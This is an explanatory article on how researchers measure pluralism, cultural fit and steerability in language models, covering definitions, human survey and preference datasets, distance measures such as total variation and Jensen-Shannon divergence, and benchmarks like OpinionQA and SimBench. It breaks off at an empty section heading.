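# Measuring pluralism, cultural fit and steerability in deployed AI models

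## What pluralism, cultural fit and steerability mean

Pluralism, cultural fit and steerability are properties that researchers try to measure in large language models, the programs behind assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Pluralism is whether a model represents the different views people hold on a question. Cultural fit, often called cultural alignment in the literature, is how well a model's knowledge, stated values and conduct suit the people of a named culture. Steerability is how far and how accurately someone can move a model's behaviour in a direction they ask for. Researchers mostly measure these properties with benchmarks, which compare models using a fixed set of questions or tasks and a scoring rule. Each term covers several different tests, so a score means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

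### How one assistant comes to answer everybody

A developer builds an assistant in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing, much of it from the web. In post-training, the developer turns this network into an assistant by training it on instructions paired with good answers, and on human annotators' judgments about which of several answers is better. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that annotators' social positions shape what a model learns to value, and that managers and clients often choose which values the annotators should favour. Finally, the company that offers the assistant usually adds a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message.

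A model's default is what it does when nobody has asked for anything different. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's written rules for its models, describes defaults as a "best guess" for cases where the user or developer has stated no preference. Users and developers can override many of them, including the model's point of view. OpenAI accepts in the rules themselves, the *Model Spec* (2025), that its defaults will not work for all users and contexts.

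Most people probably never change a model's default behaviour, so the defaults reach a very large number of users. Two neighbours on opposite sides of a local dispute, for example, can type the same question and both get the default. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, from January 2026, sets out how the company wants its general-access models to behave. In it, Anthropic says that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

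Post-training may also narrow what that default draws on. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, had a language model label 5.6 million items from public datasets. It labelled about 65% of a pretraining set as having explicit cultural content, compared with 12% of an instruction set, 18% of a preference-training set, and under 1% of a reasoning-training set. Much of the drop occurs because the later sets contain a lot of mathematics and code. But the share also fell within the humanities and arts, from 88% in the pretraining set to 49% in the instruction set. The comparison is slightly biased against the later sets, because the researchers labelled whole documents from pretraining but only the prompts from the later sets. The study also measured training data, not what models know, and a model may keep knowledge that its later training seldom covers.

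### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, gave the definitions that most later work uses. They start by distinguishing correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if it can be verified conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The set of reasonable answers to a question is its Overton window, a term borrowed from political science, where it means the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.

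A model shows **Overton pluralism** if its response, or set of responses, presents all the reasonable views on a question. It fails if it leaves out a reasonable view or includes an unreasonable one. This kind of pluralism suits advice, where a confident one-sided answer can sway the person asking. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. If they count a fringe claim as reasonable, the model will give it the same standing as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, though they add that the models of the time were poor at this.

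**Steerable pluralism** means that a model faithfully adopts a perspective when told to. The perspective can be a value, a school of thought or a group of people, and the response must be consistent with it or follow from it. If post-training leaves a model able to express only one outlook, the model is of little use to people who do not share that outlook. Here too someone must set limits, because few developers want a model to adopt every perspective on request. When the perspective is a broadly defined group, the model may respond with a stereotype.

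**Distributional pluralism** means that a model gives each answer about as often as a named population does. If 30% of a city's residents choose an option in a survey, the model should choose it in about 30% of its runs. Researchers want this when a model stands in for a population, for instance to test a questionnaire before giving it to real people. One drawback is that the model will often express a harmful opinion if many people in the population hold it. Another is that a general-purpose assistant has no obvious population to match.

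Early evidence suggested that post-training reduces this last kind of pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared pretrained and post-trained versions of LLaMA, LLaMA 2, Gemma and GPT-3 on questions from international opinion surveys. Every post-trained version matched the answers of people in the United States, Japan and Germany less closely than its pretrained counterpart did. These models are now outdated, and the researchers were not sure that the two GPT-3 versions were the same model before and after post-training.

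### One question, three tests

In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) show how the definitions differ by asking whether a city should expand car-free streets. In their hypothetical city, half of the residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access. The three models that follow are our own illustration.

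A model passes the Overton test if it sets out all three positions, with the best reasons for each, every time the subject comes up. The same model fails the steerable test if it still sets out all three when asked to give priority to people with limited mobility. It also fails the distributional test if, when made to pick one option, it picks the expansion with exemptions in all 100 runs, since only 30% of residents choose it.

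Suppose a model follows the instruction about limited mobility well. Its answers cover how people would reach their doors, support keeping access for adapted vehicles, and assess each street by that priority. This model passes the steerable test. Without the instruction, however, 100% of its answers support a broad expansion, which only half the residents prefer, and leave out the other two views.

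The last example is a model that replies with a single option and no discussion, choosing the three options in 50, 30 and 20 of a hundred runs. This split matches the residents perfectly, but each user sees only one view, and the instruction about mobility changes nothing. The hundred replies together contain every position, and the 2024 definition allows a set of responses to count. Whether this model passes the Overton test therefore depends on whether the tester looks at all hundred replies or only the one a user reads.

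Sorensen and colleagues warned that a single model might not be able to satisfy all three definitions, and thought that Overton and distributional pluralism in particular could conflict. In the streets example, the view of the 20% would appear in every reply under Overton pluralism, but in only a fifth of replies under distributional pluralism. The definitions conflict for any one reply, but they need not conflict for a model as a whole, which could lay out the views in conversation and match the shares when it fills in a survey. Wu and Bodhwani accept that one system can pursue several of these aims, as long as each is supported by its own evidence.

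Variety and neutrality are looser ideas that are often used in place of pluralism, but should not be. A model can produce many different answers that no resident supports, and a model that nearly always gives the same answer may be right to do so if nearly all the residents agree. A politically neutral model can still leave out most of the views by giving bland, centrist replies. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), summarising earlier measurements, reports a moderate negative correlation between how many viewpoints a model's responses cover and how politically neutral they are.

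### Three senses of cultural fit

Under a common definition, an AI system is culturally aligned if it mirrors the collective beliefs, values and norms of a group of users. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) cites and criticises this definition. People may want other things besides mirrored values. In *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation*, Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues (2026) give an example that helps to separate these wants, in which a user from Japan asks for help apologising to an older colleague for a mistake at work.

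The model may have **cultural knowledge** that a quiz can check, such as how people address a senior colleague and which forms of apology are usual.

It may **express the culture's typical values**, answering questions about family, work or authority as people in Japan tend to. *CultureMINE* (2026), which catalogues datasets and methods in this area, distinguishes predicting how a country's people answer a values survey from behaving in agreement with their values. A model might do the first and not the second.

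Or the model may **behave suitably towards members of the culture**, which is what the user in the example needs. As Nejadgholi and colleagues say, it is accurate that Japanese workplaces value formality, but a model that presents this as a universal rule ignores differences between regions, generations and firms, and comes close to stereotyping. They use "sensitivity" for how a model frames cultural difference in its first reply, and "competence" for its ability to adapt as the conversation goes on. For example, the model should change the draft if the user adds that the colleague is an old friend, and a quiz score cannot show whether it will. Their scheme deliberately has no level for holding a culture's values, because they do not assume that a model has attitudes of its own.

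Published benchmarks cover these senses unevenly. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) sorts 20 of them by whether they treat culture as knowledge, preference (shared values), dynamics (conduct in context) or bias (the stereotypes a model repeats). Most of the prominent ones deal with knowledge or preference. The boundaries between these categories are not firm, so the same benchmark can be classified differently. The paper's text puts NormAd, in which models judge everyday etiquette in 75 countries, under preference, but Sahu and colleagues, who use the same scheme, give it as an example of dynamics.

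AlKhamissi and colleagues also object that many benchmarks treat a country as a culture and overlook the variety inside it. A model that always gives the majority's answer for Japan may score well for cultural fit on a test of Japanese values, but it isn't pluralistic, because it leaves out every Japanese person who disagrees.

### Steering a model and personalising it

Steerability is broader than steerable pluralism. It also covers requests for shorter replies or a warmer tone, which don't involve a perspective. Within steerable pluralism, an instruction can name a value or a group, and the two are tested differently. If a user writes "Give priority to access for people with limited mobility", a tester can check whether the reply follows from that value. Checking a reply to "Answer as people with limited mobility would" requires a record of what those people think.

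Personalisation aims for a response that suits one particular user. Products do this with features such as custom instructions and memory, which OpenAI counts as parts of the product and not of the model. Sorensen and colleagues treated personalisation as an application of steerable pluralism, whereas Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a separate aim alongside pluralism. Separating the two seems better for measurement. Suppose a wheelchair user favours a broad car-free zone because she finds crossings safer without traffic. An assistant that remembers this and plans her routes accordingly has served her well, but this isn't evidence that the model can represent wheelchair users in general, many of whom may want vehicle access. Similarly, a model that predicted the group's opinions perfectly could still get hers wrong.

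### What makes a claim testable

The statement "this model is pluralistic" cannot be tested as it stands. Wu and Bodhwani argue that it becomes testable once it names the desired behaviour and the human reference, meaning the people whose recorded judgments define success. The reference may be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup such as women over 60. For example, a test could disprove the claim that "the model chooses among three street plans in the same proportions as the adult residents of this city did in this survey."

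Whether a model matches people's answers can depend on whether it is compared with the whole population or with each group. In one of their examples, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question. In the first group 80% say yes, and in the second 20% do. The model reverses these rates, answering yes 20% of the time for the first group and 80% for the second. Its overall rate is 50%, the same as for the two groups combined, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group.

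Wu and Bodhwani collected 70 works, of which 29 specified both a kind of pluralism and a human reference grounded in data. The other 41 should not all be counted as failures, because they include research in neighbouring areas that did not aim to do this. Only four of the 29 dealt with Overton pluralism, and all four used a whole population as the reference. None tested whether a model covers the views that members of a particular country or subgroup regard as reasonable.

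Even a well-specified claim needs a reliable test, meaning one that gives the same result when someone repeats it or trivially rewords it. If a model's apparent opinion on car-free streets reverses when someone reorders the answer options, the score reflects the order of the options at least as much as the model.

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is named after. A quiz about festivals and food may be reliable but still lack construct validity as a test of "cultural competence" if a model could score well on it and still offend someone who asks for help with an apology. Nejadgholi and colleagues found that researchers use terms such as cultural awareness, sensitivity and competence interchangeably, sometimes within one paper, which makes such mismatches hard to notice.

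### What people think and what a model should say

Even a valid test of this sort measures a relation between a model and some people, which does not settle how the model should behave. Wu and Bodhwani separate these two questions. In their account, a model that estimates public opinion should preserve the proportions it finds, while a tool for public deliberation may deliberately give neglected arguments more room than their share of support. An assistant might do something different from both when a resident asks for advice.

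Developers make this choice whether or not they measure anything. Anthropic wants Claude, by default, to give balanced information on political questions and not volunteer political opinions, and it lets businesses that build on Claude change these defaults within limits. It also acknowledges that its approach to ethics is not fully neutral between philosophical positions. OpenAI argues that greater intelligence would not remove the need to choose, because intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs a model should make between values. A survey can show that 20% of residents want to keep their streets open to cars, but developers must still decide whether an assistant should mention that view in every answer, in a fifth of them, or only when someone asks.

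## The human data that models are compared with

To judge whether a model matches the residents of a city, researchers need to know what the residents think. Some benchmarks, such as OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, reuse opinion surveys. Other researchers show people a model's responses and ask which they prefer, or whether a response is safe.

These two kinds of data can give different results. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose between responses to everyday requests such as travel advice. Most of the responses varied along two dimensions of values that account for much of the difference between countries in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. These dimensions did not explain differences between countries in the choices people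 made, although people within each country differed a great deal. What a country's people say about God or abortion may therefore be a poor guide to what they want from an assistant on everyday requests.

### How researchers build a human reference

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific, a company that finds people for paid online studies. They matched their British and American samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, and ran 33 smaller studies in other countries. Britain and the United States supplied over 40% of the participants, as Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLURAL*. By our calculation, the other studies averaged fewer than 30 people each, too few to represent a country.

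The wording of a task affects the answers. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to talk to models about anything they liked, something that mattered to them, and something controversial in their community. One model, zephyr-7b, ranked high in the controversial conversations but not in the open ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse. Translation is another source of error. Zhang and colleagues used professional translators and dropped requests that made little sense abroad, such as one about the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Wu and Bodhwani warn that even with such care, an apparent difference between countries may come from the translation or from how each survey was run.

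It also matters whether researchers record who gave each answer. The French government's website compar:IA, described in *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026), lets visitors compare two unnamed models without opening an account. This attracts many votes, but nobody can check whether older and younger visitors disagreed. Researchers can also lose disagreement they have recorded. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) discusses a project that collected 37,710 comparisons of images of public spaces, using criteria such as safety and comfort. The project used majority votes to label images as preferred or rejected for training. Neutral answers were common, and some may have reflected real disagreement or a trade-off between the criteria.

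Finally, researchers weight the answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. Suppose under-40s make up 70% of a sample but only half of a city's adults. If 60% of them favour car-free streets, compared with 30% of older people, the raw result is 51% in favour and the weighted result is 45%. Weighting cannot correct for differences between the people in a group who take part and those who don't. If the over-40s who join online panels are keener on car-free streets than other people their age, the weighted result will still be too high.

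### The main collections and the disagreement they found

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents DICES, a collection of judgments about whether a chatbot replied safely when people tried to provoke it. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents HUMAINE, a larger project by researchers at Prolific. Each participant talked to two unnamed models at once and then compared them on five measures, including trust and communication style.

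| Collection | People | Where | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries | 8,011 conversations with 21 models |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | 233,319 comparisons |
| DICES | 296, before quality checks | India and US | 1,340 conversations, most with at least 60 raters |
| HUMAINE | 23,404 | UK and US | 119,890 judgments on 28 models |
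| compar:IA | Not recorded | Mostly French speakers | Over 250,000 votes by February 2026 |

The amounts of data are not directly comparable. A HUMAINE participant gave five judgments on a single pair of models, while a comparison in Community Alignment, the dataset Zhang and colleagues released with their survey, is one choice from four responses.

Kirk and colleagues found that PRISM participants rated models' replies differently even when their prompts were nearly identical, as when seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Even the most popular model in the American sample had at most a 45% chance of being someone's first choice among four models. Rankings also varied by region, with Mistral-7b rising seven places among participants from Africa. But rankings varied between random samples of 100 people too, so some of the regional shifts may be due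 to chance.

Age divided people more than ethnicity or politics did in HUMAINE. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a 2025 model from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so their ranks are unstable. But the groups contributed similar numbers of comparisons, so noise alone probably doesn't explain why the shifts by age were about twice as large.

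DICES shows how much depends on whose judgment counts as correct. In its smaller set of 350 conversations, the majority vote of American raters differed from a safety expert's judgment on 34%. In nearly all of these cases, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe. The larger set has raters in both India and the United States, which allows a comparison between countries, but the paper concentrates on the smaller set. Aroyo and colleagues admit that they cannot fully separate sincere disagreement from careless rating. They removed 19 of the smaller set's 123 raters, including people who gave every conversation the same label. Such uniform labels usually indicate carelessness but could occasionally reflect an honest opinion.

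### Views that nobody can choose

People who compare responses can only choose from what they are offered. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidates are secular, a religious rater has to pick one of them, and the data will show a preference for secular comfort no matter how many religious raters are recruited.

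The researchers gave the requests from their survey to 21 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. A language model acting as a judge placed each response on two dimensions of values. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, such as economic security, to self-expression. In English, almost all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expressive side. When a model wrote four responses independently, at least one was traditional in only 15% of cases, and at least one expressed survival values in 30%. Some models moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. All these models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

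Zhang and colleagues summarise the gap by saying that the English responses matched only 41% of people's preference scores. They took the lowest score that any model received on each of the two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure excludes every case in which a participant chose the fourth option, an ordinary response from Llama 3.3. Participants chose this option 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India. The 41% is therefore good evidence that the models covered a narrow range of values, but it doesn't mean the other 59% of people disliked what the models wrote.

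When the researchers asked one model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a response expressing survival values rose from 30% to 53%. They then trained models on different sets of candidates, using prompts from PRISM. Training on independently written candidates barely moved a model towards the intended values, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. Models trained on the diverse candidates beat the originals in around 70 to 90% of comparisons. The same model judge chose the preferred responses for training and scored the results, so the experiment shows that the candidates limit what a model can learn, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the outcome.

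Community Alignment uses this method for the first turn of each conversation, with three diverse responses and one ordinary one. How the candidates differ still depends on the model. People can fill gaps by writing their own answers, which Zhang and colleagues let them do in a pilot study with about 200 people per country. But written answers take longer to collect, and someone has to decide which ones express the same view.

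### How many people are behind a percentage

Human percentages are estimates, and for small groups they are rough ones. The calculations here are our own. Suppose a survey includes 50 women over 60, and 20% of them want to keep the streets open to cars. For a simple random sample, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. Here p is the share who chose the answer and n is the number of respondents:

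√(0.20 × 0.80 / 50) ≈ 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points.

If 20% of 50 women over 60 in a survey give a particular answer, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 31%. A model that predicts 22% looks better than one that predicts 26% because it is closer to the survey's figure. But the second model is closer to the true share if that share is above 24%, and a survey of 50 people will often be wrong by four points or more. Even a model that predicted the true share exactly would miss the survey's figure by about 4.5 points on average. Reducing the standard error to one point would take a survey of 1,600 women over 60.

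Combining characteristics quickly makes the groups small. In a national survey of 1,200 people, four age bands, two sexes and five religious groups make 40 combinations, with an average of 30 people in each. But a religion with 4% of the population would have only 48 respondents, or about six for each combination of age and sex. One person changing their mind would then move the group's result by about 17 percentage points.

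Researchers can recruit extra people from small groups. Aroyo and colleagues, for example, aimed for ten raters in each of 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. But with ten people, an estimated share of 20% still has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Every rater judged all 350 conversations, which gives a detailed picture of those raters but does not make them more representative of their groups.

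Researchers can also use data from larger groups to improve estimates for small ones. Petrova and colleagues' statistical model does this by estimating separate effects for age, ethnicity and politics and adding them together. This makes the estimates steadier, but it assumes that being older changes people's preferences in the same way whatever their ethnicity or politics. Wu and Bodhwani accept such methods if researchers state the assumptions, and recommend publishing the size of each group alongside its result.

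### Real respondents and invented personas

Because recruiting real people is expensive, some researchers use synthetic profiles instead. PERSONA, a test set that Castricato and colleagues published in 2025, uses profiles that combine demographic details with individual quirks. Such profiles are useful for testing how well a model can be controlled, because a researcher can change a persona's religion, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model's response changes. But as Wu and Bodhwani say, a plausible persona is not equivalent to a sampled respondent. Synthetic profiles cannot show how many real people hold a view, because whoever generates them decides how common each view will be.

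For PLURAL, Agarwal and colleagues took the survey answers of 2,000 people, 100 from each of 20 countries, and used language models to turn them into about 500,000 examples. Each example has a request, a response that the person would supposedly prefer, and one that they would not. The values come from the respondents, but the respondents never saw these responses. A classifier could identify a respondent's country from the original answers 89% of the time and from the generated examples 78% of the time (guessing would give 20%), so the examples preserved most but not all of the differences between countries.

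Basing training examples on real survey answers seems to have helped. In a test for India, Agarwal and colleagues trained one model on examples based on survey answers and another on the same number of examples based on invented personas. The survey-based examples reduced the model's error against a profile of Indian values by 18.1%, compared with 7.0% for the persona-based examples. However, the test covered only one country and used a model as the judge.

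### Old and leaked answers

Human data also goes out of date. Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM in late 2023, using models they had told to answer in 50 words or fewer. People used to the assistants of late 2026 might judge the same replies more harshly. Opinions change too. The answers behind PLURAL date from 2017 to 2022, and the value profiles Agarwal and colleagues tested against come from GLOBE, a study of middle managers published in 2004. If a model's answers about India in 2026 differ from GLOBE's data, the model may be wrong or India may have changed since the study.

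Models may also have seen the answers already. Organisations publish survey results online, where developers may collect them for pretraining. A model could then reproduce a country's percentages from memory and appear to understand its people. This may not matter to someone who only wants the old result, but it would be misleading as evidence that the model can predict answers to a new question. Researchers cannot tell from a high score alone whether the model recalled the answers or predicted them.

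Agarwal and colleagues put a country's GLOBE scores into the instructions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, but its open-ended answers often came no closer to the country's profile. Leaked survey results may therefore inflate a model's test scores more on tests that repeat the survey's questions than on tests that consist of requests for advice on realistic problems.

Benchmarks can also overlap, because many draw on the same few surveys. A developer who trains a model on one and tests it on another may be reusing the same respondents' answers. Agarwal and colleagues reduced this risk by training and testing on different studies. A stronger check is to use questions with unpublished results, or answers collected after the model's training ended.

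## Comparing a model's answers with a population's answers

To test distributional pluralism, researchers put a survey question to a model, work out how often it gives each answer, and measure how far those shares are from the population's. For one international survey question, people chose whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports that 41.2% of respondents in the United States and 83.08% in Russia chose the economy. An Anthropic model of the time gave that answer a probability of 1.35%, about 40 percentage points below the American figure and 82 below the Russian one. Most questions have more than two options, so researchers need a formula that combines the gaps for each option into one number.

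### Three measures of distance

**Total variation distance** adds up the gaps, ignoring whether they are positive or negative, and halves the sum:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of people who chose option i, and qᵢ is the share of the model's answers that chose it. The distance runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. A distance of 0.1 means that 10% of the model's answers would have to move to other options to match people's.

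Suppose people divide 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 between three options, and a model divides its answers 0.7, 0.3 and 0.0. (This example and the calculations for it are our own.) The distance is

½ (|0.7 − 0.7| + |0.2 − 0.3| + |0.1 − 0.0|) = 0.1.

This score looks good even though the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. A second model with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 also scores 0.1, although it gives all three answers.

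**Jensen-Shannon divergence** tells these two models apart. It compares each set of shares with the average of the two, M = ½(P + Q):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

An option with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum, so the result stays finite. The measure again runs from 0 to 1. The model that lost an answer scores 0.057 and the other scores 0.010. This measure therefore suits questions where rare answers matter, though 0.057 still looks small to anyone who doesn't know an answer is missing. Wu and Bodhwani ask for a measure of how well the shares match and separate evidence that a model has kept the range of human answers. Some researchers report the square root of the divergence, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, which turns 0.057 into 0.24. It therefore helps to check which of the two a paper uses.

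Neither measure takes account of the order of the options. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, imagine a question that everybody answers with "a great deal". One model always answers "a fair amount" and another always answers "not at all". Total variation is 1 for both, although the first is plainly closer. **Wasserstein distance** is the least work needed to turn one set of shares into the other, where moving answers further along the scale counts as more work. For options numbered 1 to N, it is

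W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|, summed from k = 1 to N − 1,

where F(k) is the share of answers at option k or below. On a four-point scale, the first model's distance is 1 and the second's is 3. This suits scales that run from agreement to disagreement, if it is reasonable to treat the steps between options as equal. It makes no sense for a list of religions.

How closely a model's answers appear to match a population's can depend on the measure. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models' answers to a security survey with those of human experts. The models' answers looked close to the experts' on one measure, but most models matched much less well on a stricter one. Each model's distribution of answers stayed almost the same when the researchers repeated the test, so chance doesn't explain the mismatch. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) reports both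 total variation and Wasserstein distance, which lets readers see whether a result depends on treating the answer options as ordered.

### What a good overall score can hide

A population's shares are a weighted average of the shares in its groups:

P(answer) = Σ w_g × P(answer | group g),

where w_g is the fraction of the population in group g, and the groups don't overlap. Errors in different groups can therefore cancel out, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example of a model that reverses two equal groups' rates of 0.8 and 0.2. The total variation distance for the whole population is 0, but within each group it is ½(|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6.

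A matching average can be just as misleading. If half of a population chooses 1 on a five-point scale and half chooses 5, a model that always chooses 3 has the right average but never gives an answer that anyone chose. *Beyond Averages* (2026) therefore uses a survey about 12 combinations of brand and sales promotion to score models on whether they reproduce the average response to each combination, whether their responses rise and fall across the combinations as people's do, and whether they reproduce the full spread of answers.

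Human shares also contain sampling error, so a small difference between two models' distances may mean nothing.

### Three ways to obtain a model's shares

The model's answers in this comparison depend on elicitation, the way researchers obtain them. Researchers can read the **option probabilities**, the probabilities the model assigns to "A", "B" or "C" as the next piece of text. They can take **repeated samples** by asking the question many times and counting the answers. Or they can ask for **stated percentages**, the model's written estimates of the share of people who would choose each option.

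Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared these approaches using political questions, international survey questions, and a new set of questions about which books people would like to read. Instead of asking each question many times, they had the model write a sequence of 30 answers in one reply. The models had to answer for a named group, such as Democrats. These are the average total variation distances, where lower is better:

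| Method | GPT-4 | Anthropic's Opus | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.229 | 0.226 | 0.244 |
| 30 answers in one reply | 0.278 | 0.325 | 0.328 |
| Option probabilities | 0.550 | Not reported | 0.495 |

Guessing that every option is equally popular gives 0.363. GPT-4 did much better or much worse than that, depending on how the researchers questioned it.

An experiment with a biased coin shows that lack of knowledge is not the only reason a model's answers can differ from a population's. Meister and colleagues told a model the probability of heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it assigned to the answer options were badly wrong, even though the prompt contained the right number. The model came much closer when it stated percentages or wrote out a sequence of 30 flips. Option probabilities tend to concentrate on one or two answers, especially in models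 trained on human feedback.

Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two rows of the table a "knowledge-to-simulation gap". Some of this gap is probably due to chance. They calculated that even 30 draws from the true human shares would miss those shares by 0.115 on average, so a model that simulated people perfectly would still score worse on 30 answers than on stated percentages.

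Stated percentages show what a model can report about a population, not how it behaves. A model might correctly state that a city's residents split 50%, 30% and 20% over car-free streets, yet recommend the same option every time someone asks. Its stated percentages would get a perfect score, but the model would not be distributionally pluralistic. Researchers need option probabilities or repeated samples to check that property. Stated percentages are more useful for someone who only wants to forecast a survey, although the human standard for such forecasts is not very high. Paid participants who guessed other people's opinions on two of the three question sets averaged 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4, and people are known to be poor at guessing what their political opponents think.

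The gap between methods persisted in 2026. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested models on the World Values Survey. Asking for a distribution produced Jensen-Shannon divergences of about 0.037 to 0.046 among models that gave valid output, while asking for single answers produced divergences of 0.23 to 0.38. The same models did no better than simple statistical methods at predicting individuals' answers.

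Pretrained models cause a further problem because they may put most of their probability on text that isn't one of the options. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) shows how this distorts total variation. If a model gives every valid answer a probability near zero, the distance comes out at about 0.5, because the human shares add up to 1 and the formula halves the sum of the differences. The model then looks half right even though it hasn't matched any of the human shares. Researchers usually avoid this by rescaling the valid answers' probabilities to add up to 1, but the rescaled score no longer shows how rarely the model would have given a valid answer.

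### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Two projects from 2023 established this kind of test. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the whole American population and with 60 groups inside it. They used option probabilities, left out refusals to answer, and calculated each model's score as the average over all questions of

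1 − W(P, Q) / (N − 1).

A score of 1 is a perfect match. Each of the 60 groups matched the population as a whole more closely than any model did. Most models matched the population about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, one of the models trained on human feedback, typically put over 99% of its probability on a single option. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which roughly matched the most common view among liberals but left out the liberals who disagreed.

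It is easy to score high on this scale. By our calculation, if people split 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent across the options of a four-point question, a model that spreads its answers evenly scores 0.83. The small OpenAI model ada scored between 0.79 and 0.83 for income and ideological groups, higher than any other model tested, perhaps because it spread its answers more evenly. Santurkar and colleagues called OpinionQA a probe and not a benchmark to optimise, partly because an exact match with public opinion may not be desirable.

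Durmus and colleagues extended the approach to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, which has 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, again using the probabilities it gave each answer option, and scored its similarity to each country's answers as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages.

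These results are dated, and how the researchers obtained them matters just as much. Both projects used option probabilities, so their low scores show that the models' choices were narrow, but not how much the models knew about public opinion.

### SimBench and newer tests

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, personality questionnaires and choices between gambles. Participants came from more than 130 countries, but all the questions are in English. The score is based on how much a model improves on an even guess, U:

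S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U))

A score of 100 is a perfect match, 0 is no better than guessing, and a negative score is worse than guessing. Hu and colleagues replace the denominator with its average over the dataset, because the basic formula breaks down when people split evenly among the answers. The model in our first example, which left out the answer chosen by 10% of people, would score 73 on the basic formula. So SimBench, like total variation, can give a fairly high score to a model that leaves out a minority's answer.

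Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.80. DeepSeek-R1 was the best open-weight model, at 34.52, and ten models scored below zero. The models did best on ordinary survey questions and worse on choices, such as whom to save in a moral dilemma. Even the leading models often did worse than guessing on conspiracy beliefs, on manipulative personality traits, and on how funny people find jokes. Extra reasoning before answering made little difference. All the models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about the assistants people use in late 2026.

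In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked eight models, including the newer GPT-5, to state percentages for 144 World Values Survey questions. They compared the results with answers from 66 countries and regions. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.8621, on the same scale as OpinionQA. OpinionQA used different questions and elicited answers differently, so this score doesn't show how much models have improved since 2023.

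Liu and colleagues offer a more useful comparison for DeepSeek-R1, which scored 0.8972 for the United States and 0.7855 for Egypt. They also scored the average of all the countries' answers against each country. For most countries, this average matched people's answers better than DeepSeek-R1 did. A score near 0.8 therefore doesn't show that a model has captured anything specific to a country. (Liu and colleagues also tested prompts that named the country, which is a test of steering.)

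### Does post-training remove diversity or move it?

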